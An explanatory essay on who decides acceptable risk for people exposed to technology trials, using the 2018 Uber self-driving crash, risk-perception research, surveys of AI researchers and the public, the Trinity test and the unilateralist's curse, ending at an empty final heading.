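# Who decides what risk is acceptable for people who never agreed to a technology's trial

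## What makes a new technology an experiment on people who never agreed to it?

Developers often test new technologies where other people live and work. A test car shares its road with pedestrians, a rocket flies over houses, and a software company may run a trial on customers who think they are using the ordinary product. Each of these is a risk imposition, an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The people who bear the risk have usually had no part in deciding how much risk to allow.

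### The crash in Tempe

A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, according to KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in California. She was pushing a bicycle across a main road on a Sunday night. Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had used the car's logs to reconstruct the trip to fractions of a second.

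The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a driving system still under development. The software steered, braked and changed lanes by itself along an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped, while an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber kept 40 such cars and 254 operators in Tempe to test the system and collect data for improving it. Its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

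Arizona had allowed the tests without examining them. A 2015 governor's order permitted automated cars on public roads as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct the car's movement if necessary. It did not tell the state's transport department to ask for applications. A second order, issued seventeen days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car. Uber always had somebody in the car, so it filed nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, had published voluntary guidance on automated driving.

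The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classed her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then held off braking for a full second. Uber had built in that delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. By the end of that second, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limit, and the design ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alert and then hit her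 at 39 miles per hour.

The safety of the test depended on the operator. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward it. She looked up roughly one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had ridden in the front passenger seat, but Uber dropped that position after simplifying how events were logged, which let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

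Herzberg could have seen a car coming, since its headlights were in view when she began to cross the northbound lanes. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, though a brick pattern there looked like a footpath. The methamphetamine level in her blood suggested impairment, and the NTSB listed her crossing among the contributing factors. But Uber had no duty under Arizona's testing rules to tell people on the street about the trial, because the state required nothing more of a test car with an operator on board than of any other car. No pedestrian could have worked out from the roadside that the software made no allowance for someone crossing outside a crosswalk, or that the operator was watching television. Uber, however, knew that people would cross this way. It trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they saw them routinely.

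An ordinary driver might have killed Herzberg too, but Uber's test probably removed a protection that the same car would have given her with a customer at the wheel. The car, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with collision warning and automatic braking. Uber had these switched off whenever its software was driving, because the radars of the two systems could interfere and the brakes had no way of ranking conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scene on a closed track, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

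### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

The NTSB does not assign blame, and its list of causes runs from the operator's phone to the state's lack of oversight. Another way to analyse the case is by each person's relation to the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) starts from a three-party model, in which any decision about risk involves people who decide, people who benefit and people who are exposed. These roles are "distinct but compatible", so one person can hold two or all three. A climber who picks her own route holds all three. The method then looks for ethically problematic combinations, and an obvious candidate is the one in which those who decide also benefit while others are exposed.

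Tempe comes close to that. Uber decided how to test its automated cars, and the governor decided to allow it. Uber stood to gain a product. The public might also benefit later, if the tests succeeded and automated cars proved safer than human drivers. The tests put the operator at risk, who was trained and paid, along with everyone else using the road, who had neither training nor pay.

A developer is a person or organisation that builds a technology and decides on its testing or release. Developers also benefit from the technology, but often bear little of the physical risk. An enthusiast is an early adopter, hobbyist or advocate who chooses to use or promote a technology before it is well understood. Uber offered free rides in its test cars until November 2017, and someone who took one for the novelty would be an enthusiast, because they accepted the risk willingly and got a free ride in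 return. Enthusiasts have no formal power to decide, though their eagerness may count as evidence that the public wants the technology.

An unaware user uses a product or service without knowing that it is experimental or that a test is being run on them. They have chosen the product and get whatever benefit it brings, but they have not chosen the test. A bystander, such as Herzberg, is exposed to a technology's risks without using it or taking part in its testing. Neither has given informed consent, which is a voluntary agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse.

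Whoever decides whether to go ahead with a technology also decides, openly or by default, what risk is acceptable. Acceptable risk here means the level the decision-maker treats as low enough to go ahead, whether or not going ahead is justified. Some organisations state the maximum risk they will accept, called a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan that could have included one.

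Putting a figure on risk also requires choosing what to count. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it is. This product doesn't show how the danger is spread among people. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person is harmed during a stated period or event. Collective risk is the expected number of people harmed in the exposed population, which is the sum of the individual risks.

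Suppose a developer can test a technology in a town of 50,000 people or a hamlet of ten. In the town, each resident would have a one-in-a-million chance of being killed in a year, so the collective risk would be 50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05 expected deaths a year, or one every twenty years. In the hamlet, each resident would have a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the collective risk would be 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 expected deaths a year. The hamlet would have a fifth of the town's expected deaths, but each resident would face a thousand times the risk. The developer could test only in the hamlet under a limit of 0.02 expected deaths a year, but only in the town under a limit of one in 100,000 on each person's annual risk.

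### Technology as a social experiment

Such calculations need probabilities, which may not exist yet for a new technology. Starting from this problem, a group of engineers, philosophers and sociologists describe introducing a technology into society while its effects are still largely unknown as a social experiment. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) traces the idea through several fields. In a 1983 engineering ethics textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger called engineering a form of social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the rule for it. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote in 1994 of "real-world experiments", focusing mainly on risks that nobody can predict. In 2007 a European expert group on science and governance, with Ulrike Felt as first author, treated the idea as a political issue, arguing that serious ethical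 and social issues follow if citizens are routinely enrolled in "experiments which are not called by name".

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of it in use that they cannot readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. By this test, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. He concedes that the line is hard to draw, because some effects take more experience to judge than others. For example, after more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years.

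The Tempe tests fit the definition, even though Uber's cars had made 50,000 trips round one loop. The cars had come near jaywalkers often enough for operators to call it routine, but Uber still had not given the software a way to anticipate them. Many uneventful trips are weak evidence about the rare event that kills someone, and they may even do harm, since the NTSB notes that people watch an automated system less carefully the less often it fails.

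One response is to demand better foresight before anyone is exposed. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described its limits. While a technology is young, its makers can still change it easily, but nobody knows how it will affect society. Once the effects are plain, the technology may be so entrenched that its harms are hard to undo. Van de Poel calls this the control dilemma. He writes that most attempts to escape it have tried to improve anticipation by studying social consequences early and designing with them in mind. He thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and attention drifts to thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots that consume all the matter on the planet.

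His alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it along the way. He takes this from Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal reform over revolution, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that planners with limited knowledge do best to move in small steps. Uber's response to the crash shows how quickly developers can still change a young technology. By September 2018 it had changed the software so that, in the company's own simulation, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber made this change only after Herzberg had died. Moving in small steps exposes fewer people before developers learn of a problem, but it doesn't settle who those people should be.

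### Whether "experiment" is the right word

Some philosophers find the comparison with experiments misleading, because a company launching a product usually has no hypothesis to test and does not randomly assign people to get the product or go without it. Governments have run social experiments that did try to meet this standard. The American income-maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, which van de Poel mentions, used randomised trials or close substitutes wherever possible.

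The missing hypothesis is the weaker half of this complaint, because scientists also run exploratory experiments with no theory to guide them, as Kroes (2015) points out in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*. His own objection is about control. An experimenter in the natural or social sciences stands outside a system, sets it up, fixes the conditions, and decides when to start and stop. She does not control the result, or the experiment would be pointless. Many technologies, however, work only in combination with suitable laws and people who operate them properly. Kroes calls such a combination a socio-technical system, and he doubts that anyone stands outside it and controls it as an experimenter would.

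The Tempe trial partly supports his view. The car relied on its operator for emergency braking, and the governor's orders helped make the trial possible. Still, Uber was closer to being an experimenter than the seller of a finished product is. It chose its cars' route and speed limit, recorded every trip, and halted its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. Kroes gives two reasons for treating a new technology as an experiment: close monitoring, so that somebody learns from it, and the possibility of stopping. Uber could stop its trial, but its monitoring was patchy because supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

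Van de Poel calls the introduction of a new technology a de facto experiment because it is likely to affect people in ways that nobody anticipated, even after every reasonable effort at foresight and whether or not anyone designed a study. On this view, the moral problem is exposing people to unknown harm, and the lack of a control group does not lessen it. The lack of a study may even make the problem worse, since a developer who launches without careful measurement and the power to call a halt exposes people to the same uncertainty, learns less from it, and is less able to prevent further damage. Van de Poel wants developers to turn de facto experiments into deliberate and responsible ones, and he sets out sixteen conditions for doing so.

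The two philosophers disagree less than their dispute over the word "experiment" suggests. Kroes leaves the ethics aside and asks only that anyone applying informed consent from medicine to technology account for the difference in control. That is fair, because a medical researcher knows who the subjects are and can withdraw the treatment from any of them. Uber could take its cars off the road, but it couldn't identify in advance the people who might cross their path.

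## Do people close to a technology judge its risks differently?

Who decides what risk is acceptable would matter less if developers and bystanders agreed on it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared how experts and the public judge risk, but they have rarely studied developers separately. Most experts in these studies know a technology well but have no power to release it, so their answers are only a rough guide to what developers think.

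### Chosen and unchosen risks

Chauncey Starr, who made the first well-known attempt to measure acceptable risk, was a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, as Khlaaf and Myers West recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). In 1969 he tried to work out what risks the public accepts without asking anyone. He assumed that trial and error had brought society to a roughly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so accident records would show what people were willing to accept. Economists call this method revealed preferences. Starr estimated each activity's benefit in dollars and compared it with the rate at which the activity killed people.

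Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give skiing as an example of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an involuntary one. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

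These figures are based on very little data. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) found that Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily because he had not assigned natural hazards any benefit. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable involuntary risk by about 64 and the acceptable voluntary risk by about 3.5. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen therefore considered any fixed ratio speculative.

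The estimates of benefit were also shaky. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much of the national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the utilities' recorded output and calculated no more than about $100 per person. They accepted that choice and personal control affect what risks people will take, and noted that Starr had published caveats.

Starr's method has a further problem with bystanders, because accident records count the risks people faced, whether or not they would have accepted them. Someone who lives beside a busy road may face a risk that she would refuse if she could. A low death rate from an involuntary hazard may reflect what governments and companies chose to impose, or could cheaply prevent, much more than what the people exposed thought of it.

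### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues tested Starr's conclusions with a questionnaire. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. The questionnaire covered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants scored each item's benefit to society and others scored its risk of death, giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the others in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

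In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report a 2013 online repeat of this study with 75 American adults. The participants who judged risk, for example, gave motor vehicles an average score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk level of about 6.3.

In 1978, participants judged the risk too high in half of all their judgements and acceptable in only 40 per cent. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Participants accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.42 among those who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Starr had treated voluntariness as the main influence on what people accept, but Slovic and colleagues report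 that familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge of the risk and the potential for catastrophe also seem to matter.

Many of these qualities go together. People who call a risk voluntary, for example, also tend to call it controllable and well known. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique for reducing many related ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and found two that accounted for most of the pattern. Slovic made them widely known in a 1987 article in *Science*. One, dread risk, covers hazards that people find uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfair in who benefits and who suffers. The other, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood. Dread matters most for policy because the more of it a hazard evokes, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate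 it.

People's risk ratings put the 30 items in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. But people had become more content with current risk levels, accepting them in two-thirds of their judgements. Voluntariness also had a clearer effect. After Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other characteristics, each step toward "involuntary" on a seven-point scale was associated with about 10 more points of perceived risk, on a scale where the highest average was 77. In 1978, the simple correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk was close to zero.

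But the 2013 study doesn't support the idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, because that relationship no longer appeared in its data. Participants also rated involuntary activities as more beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that society may be more willing to impose a risky technology when it promises large benefits. Both studies used small samples and compared average scores, so they can't show how an individual weighs a risk they didn't choose. They give reason to think that people mind such risks more than chosen ones, as some official limits assume, but they don't support anything like Starr's factor of 1,000.

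A bystander to a new technology faces a risk with several of the qualities that trouble people. She did not choose it, can't control it and may get none of the benefit. A developer chose the project and has some control over it. Given these findings, the two could disagree about how risky a test is even if they expected the same number of deaths.

### What experts count as risk

Slovic's group also gave the list to 15 professional risk assessors. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' risk ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each item killed in a year. Laypeople's ratings did not, even though their estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the experts'. So part of the disagreement was about what the word "risk" means. The experts meant something close to collective risk, which leaves out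 who is exposed and whether they agreed to it.

Fifteen people are too few to represent experts in general, and later studies had other weaknesses. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with laypeople. They found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits known to affect risk judgements. If most of the engineers in a study were men, for instance, their sex might explain as much of the gap between their judgements and the public's as their engineering background.

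Comparing experts with each other avoids part of this problem. In a study published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic surveyed the public and members of the Society of Toxicology, an American professional body. Toxicologists paid much more attention to dose, whereas many laypeople thought that any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was dangerous. On this point the public was often wrong. But the toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict harm to humans, a question central to their work. Toxicologists in industry also saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did.

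Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found a similar pattern in a 1993 study of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those in private laboratories, consulting firms and federal organisations. Life scientists also objected the most to imposing risks on people who have not consented, a disagreement that knowing more about radioactive decay would not settle.

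Neither study shows that working for a company makes a scientist less worried. A toxicologist who already thinks chemicals are mostly safe may be more willing to take a job at a chemical company. But the cause may not matter much to a bystander, because either way the people a company relies on to judge its risks are likely to be less worried than equally qualified people elsewhere.

### How liking a technology affects its perceived risk

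A person's feelings about a technology can also change how risky it seems. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave participants information that described either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives as high or low. People who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to lower their estimate of its risk, even though the information didn't mention risk. In another experiment, people under time pressure linked high benefit with low risk more strongly than people who had time to think. The researchers explained these results by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it.

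This would be a poor shortcut for judging technologies, since a very useful one can also be very dangerous. But not everyone seems to use it. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983), who studied individuals and found several ways of thinking about hazards. Some people were polarised, and saw whatever was highly beneficial as low in risk. Others thought in terms of trade-offs, and saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Averaging such people's scores together can hide the effect, which may be why neither the 1978 study nor its repeat found a clear relationship between the average risk and benefit scores of the 30 items.

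Enthusiasts seem likely to use the affect heuristic because they like the technology by definition. Someone thrilled by a ride in a driverless car may conclude that it is safe for pedestrians too. But the experiments did not recruit enthusiasts. The same heuristic would also lead someone who hates the technology to exaggerate its dangers. Developers may share the enthusiasts' feelings and have a financial interest, but they also see failures that passengers never hear about.

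### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the people who designed, commissioned and criticised guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He noticed that the people most certain of the missiles' accuracy were committed to the missiles and used the test results, but had not produced them. The specialists who produced the results knew how many assumptions went into them and had doubts. Opponents of the programme also had doubts, because they distrusted the institutions behind it. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

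Enthusiasts are likely to be in MacKenzie's "certainty trough", where people doubt a technology least. They are committed to the technology and hear about its successes, but few have seen its test logs. Engineers inside a developer may be less certain. Uber's engineers, for example, knew about the false alarms behind the one-second braking delay, but a passenger enjoying a free ride would have had little reason to suspect them. The executive who approves a test, however, may know no more about the logs than an enthusiast does. If MacKenzie is right, it matters a great deal who inside a company decides, and whether they hear the engineers' doubts.

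The evidence for the trough is thin. MacKenzie sketched it from what he had seen in one field and did not measure each group's certainty on a common scale. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent several years studying American climate scientists, challenged it in 2005. She found that some climate modellers were less alert to the weaknesses of their own models than scientists who worked with observations were. People who build something can become attached to it, and their careers may depend on it.

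O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, concluded that their survey supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment". They found a wide range of opinion among AI researchers, but this does not show that the researchers are uncertain, because people can disagree while each is sure of their own view. They also did not compare the researchers with committed users, a comparison that would test MacKenzie's claim.

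### AI experts and the public

Some of the largest recent surveys of experts and the public are about AI. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it had found through AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups still wanted more regulation.

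Their own survey covers 4,260 people who had recently published AI research, 77 per cent of them in universities or research organisations. They compared the answers with existing surveys of the British public:

| Question | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

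Researchers and the public had much more similar views about harm, and chose the same three leading concerns from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. In this case, insiders and outsiders seem to differ mainly on how much good the technology will do.

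An earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan's team also discuss, fits that reading. Of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Only 21 per cent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 per cent of the public. That so many people who have made a career of AI hold the mixed view suggests that liking AI doesn't always make its risks look small.

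Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar proportions in every sector thought that most people do not understand these risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. This confidence in their own profession could affect whether a company consults anyone else.

These comparisons have limits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries with a sample of the British public, although they found no substantial differences when they checked the British researchers separately. Only about 5 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about the subject than those who did not. Both this survey and Pew's date from 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so opinions may have changed. Above all, publishing a paper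 or speaking at a conference does not give anyone a say over when a product is released. The few executives who do decide would make up a tiny share of samples like these, even if they had all replied.

### Mistaken fears or different values

One of the two main explanations for a gap between experts and the public is that experts know more. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that ordinary people often get the facts about risk wrong. They judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and they pay little attention to how unlikely an outcome is if it frightens them enough. In a 1978 study, students and members of the League of Women Voters thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, but disease killed around 15 times as many. Sunstein does not think governments should ignore public values, but he wants them to follow the evidence when the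 disagreement is about facts.

*Risk within reason* makes a similar case against how society handles risk in general. It argues that people give too much weight to unlikely but striking dangers, and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while neglecting voluntary risks such as driving and diet. People who bear a risk but don't share the cost of reducing it are also likely to demand too much safety, whereas the worry about developers is that they may demand too little because others bear the harm. Neither side is neutral, and too much caution can also lead to deaths if it delays a technology that would have prevented them.

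The second explanation is that the two groups care about different things. Slovic argues that lay judgements of risk include legitimate concerns, such as fairness and catastrophe, that a count of annual deaths leaves out. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette goes further, arguing that people can rationally reject a risk that experts call small if others get the benefit or nobody asked for their consent. On this view, a developer who responds to objections with better statistics may not be addressing the reasons behind them.

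Both explanations are probably true of different disagreements, and it is often possible to tell which one applies. Whether a small dose of a chemical causes cancer is a question of fact, and a layperson who thinks that every dose is deadly is mistaken. But everyone could agree that testing in a hamlet instead of a town would cause fewer expected deaths, and still disagree about whether it is fair to concentrate the danger on ten people. Surveys can measure how many people object to that and whether developers object less, but they can't show who is right.

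According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that society must decide how much of it to tolerate. They use his view to criticise AI companies for setting their own risk thresholds.

The division is hard to keep because experts also make value judgements while measuring. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 with the example of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer may lead to needless regulation, while dismissing them may leave people exposed to a poison. Douglas argues that scientists settling such cases must consider which error would be worse. A developer faces the same choice when it decides how much evidence of danger should stop a test.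 It pays for a needless delay, but bystanders bear much of the harm if a test continues when it should have stopped.

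## How do a few developers and enthusiasts come to decide for everyone?

A company that tests a technology in public rarely needs the agreement of the people it could hurt. Sometimes a government lets the test proceed, as Arizona did with Uber. People have also exposed others to new risks by working in secret, by acting while everyone else held back, or by installing free software and leaving it to run.

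### Nobody else is asked

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, discussed early on whether their work might end life on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test.

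Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the hot air loses energy as radiation. They estimated both rates and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis.

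Nobody has established how large a risk of this kind the project would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this account and said that ignition had never been possible. Compton's own 1956 memoir describes a stricter rule, that the project must not build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

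A limit of three in a million looks strict for one person's risk, but it would have applied to all of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive. The expected death toll would have been 0.000003 × 2.3 billion = 6,900, not counting the later generations who would never have been born. Whether or not Compton ever set such a limit, very few people outside the project knew about the risk.

The bomb did not ignite the atmosphere, but it did produce fallout, which two of the project's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned about weeks before the test. The army posted radiation monitors and kept soldiers ready to evacuate nearby towns, but evacuated nobody. Radioactive dust fell on ranches and villages whose residents did not know what it was. Officials told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Congress's compensation scheme for people living downwind of nuclear tests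 did not cover New Mexico until 2025.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and his superiors in Washington could have stopped the Trinity test. They defended it as necessary to the war, which continued against Japan even though Germany, the project's original rival, had surrendered. Asking New Mexicans for permission would have given away the secret, but secrecy doesn't explain why nobody moved them. The army's cover story said that gas shells might make it necessary to evacuate a few civilians, so Groves could have moved people without mentioning a nuclear bomb.

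### The most optimistic group goes first

Secrecy left the Trinity decision to one group. A harmful release can be even more likely when many groups are free to decide, because only one of them has to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so it sprays the particles and cools the whole planet.

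Suppose that 20 groups could each release a technology that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question separately and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. Each group therefore has a 0.95 probability of holding back. The probability that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent.

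Bostrom and colleagues derive each group's chance of error from how bad the release would be. In their model, a group's estimate equals the true value of the release, V, plus a random error, and the group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative, a group wrongly goes ahead whenever its error is larger than −V, which happens with probability p. The chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each group has about a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, and four groups are enough to raise the chance of release to about 50 per cent. The 5 per cent in the first example corresponds to a worse release, with a true value of about −1.6.

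Nobody in this model is greedy, and the groups are no more likely to overestimate the benefits than to underestimate them. The average of their estimates might be very accurate, but it doesn't affect what happens, because the group with the highest estimate acts on its own estimate.

Real unilateralists often also have motives of their own. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. Many others could have done the same, and Australia then had almost no wild rabbits. Austin reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin did not consult the farmers who would suffer, and once the rabbits had spread, no one could remove them.

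The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and copy each other's tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If the 20 groups form four blocs of five, and all the groups in a bloc rely on the same study and reach the same conclusion, there are only four independent judgements. The chance of a release then falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent. If all 20 rely on one study, it falls to 5 per cent, the same as for a single group.

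| How the 20 groups reach their judgements | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each group independently | 64% | less than one in a billion |
| Four blocs of five, each bloc thinking alike | 19% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All 20 thinking alike | 5% | 5% |

Shared judgement therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes the obvious remedy, a majority vote, less effective. A majority vote among independent groups would almost never approve the harmful release, but if the groups all trusted the same faulty study, they would approve it as often as one group deciding alone. A shared bias is worse still, because if enthusiasm for the technology raised every group's chance of error from 5 to 20 per cent, and their mistakes were otherwise independent, the chance of a release would be about 99 per cent.

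Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The groups could start by sharing their data and reasoning. This may settle the matter, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus.

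A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item, so they bid less than they think it is worth. A group considering a release should likewise ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic group. In one version of the model, a group deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four groups should wait for an estimate of at least 1, the size of a typical error. Few people can make this adjustment precisely, because they don't know how many others are considering the same step or how far off their own estimate is likely to be.

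The last remedy is for a group to keep its opinion but not act on it. It could instead follow existing laws or customs, hold a vote, or go ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines. National laws help less when a risk crosses borders, because the country that has the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

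A vote also requires deciding who can vote, a question Bostrom and colleagues leave open. They mostly consider votes among those able to carry out the release, who are at least easy to identify. But they note that some people could have built the technology and stopped because they thought it was a bad idea, so counting only those who carried on tilts the result in favour. They add that if only three groups can act and two are in favour, while millions of people who would be affected are against, it may seem wrong to count only the three.

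The main objection to the principle of conformity is that it would have blocked many good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the American war in Vietnam was going, although most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that, historically, the principle might not have done more good than harm. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them.

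They reply that people may remember mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The curse could still do harm in a field that rewards whoever is first. Their last reply is that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. This is the most useful reply for bystanders, because it implies that the opinions of people who could never have acted themselves may count. Counting those opinions wouldn't always favour caution, however. If 20 parties each held a veto over a beneficial technology, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would be 64 per cent.

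### Satisfied users supply the evidence

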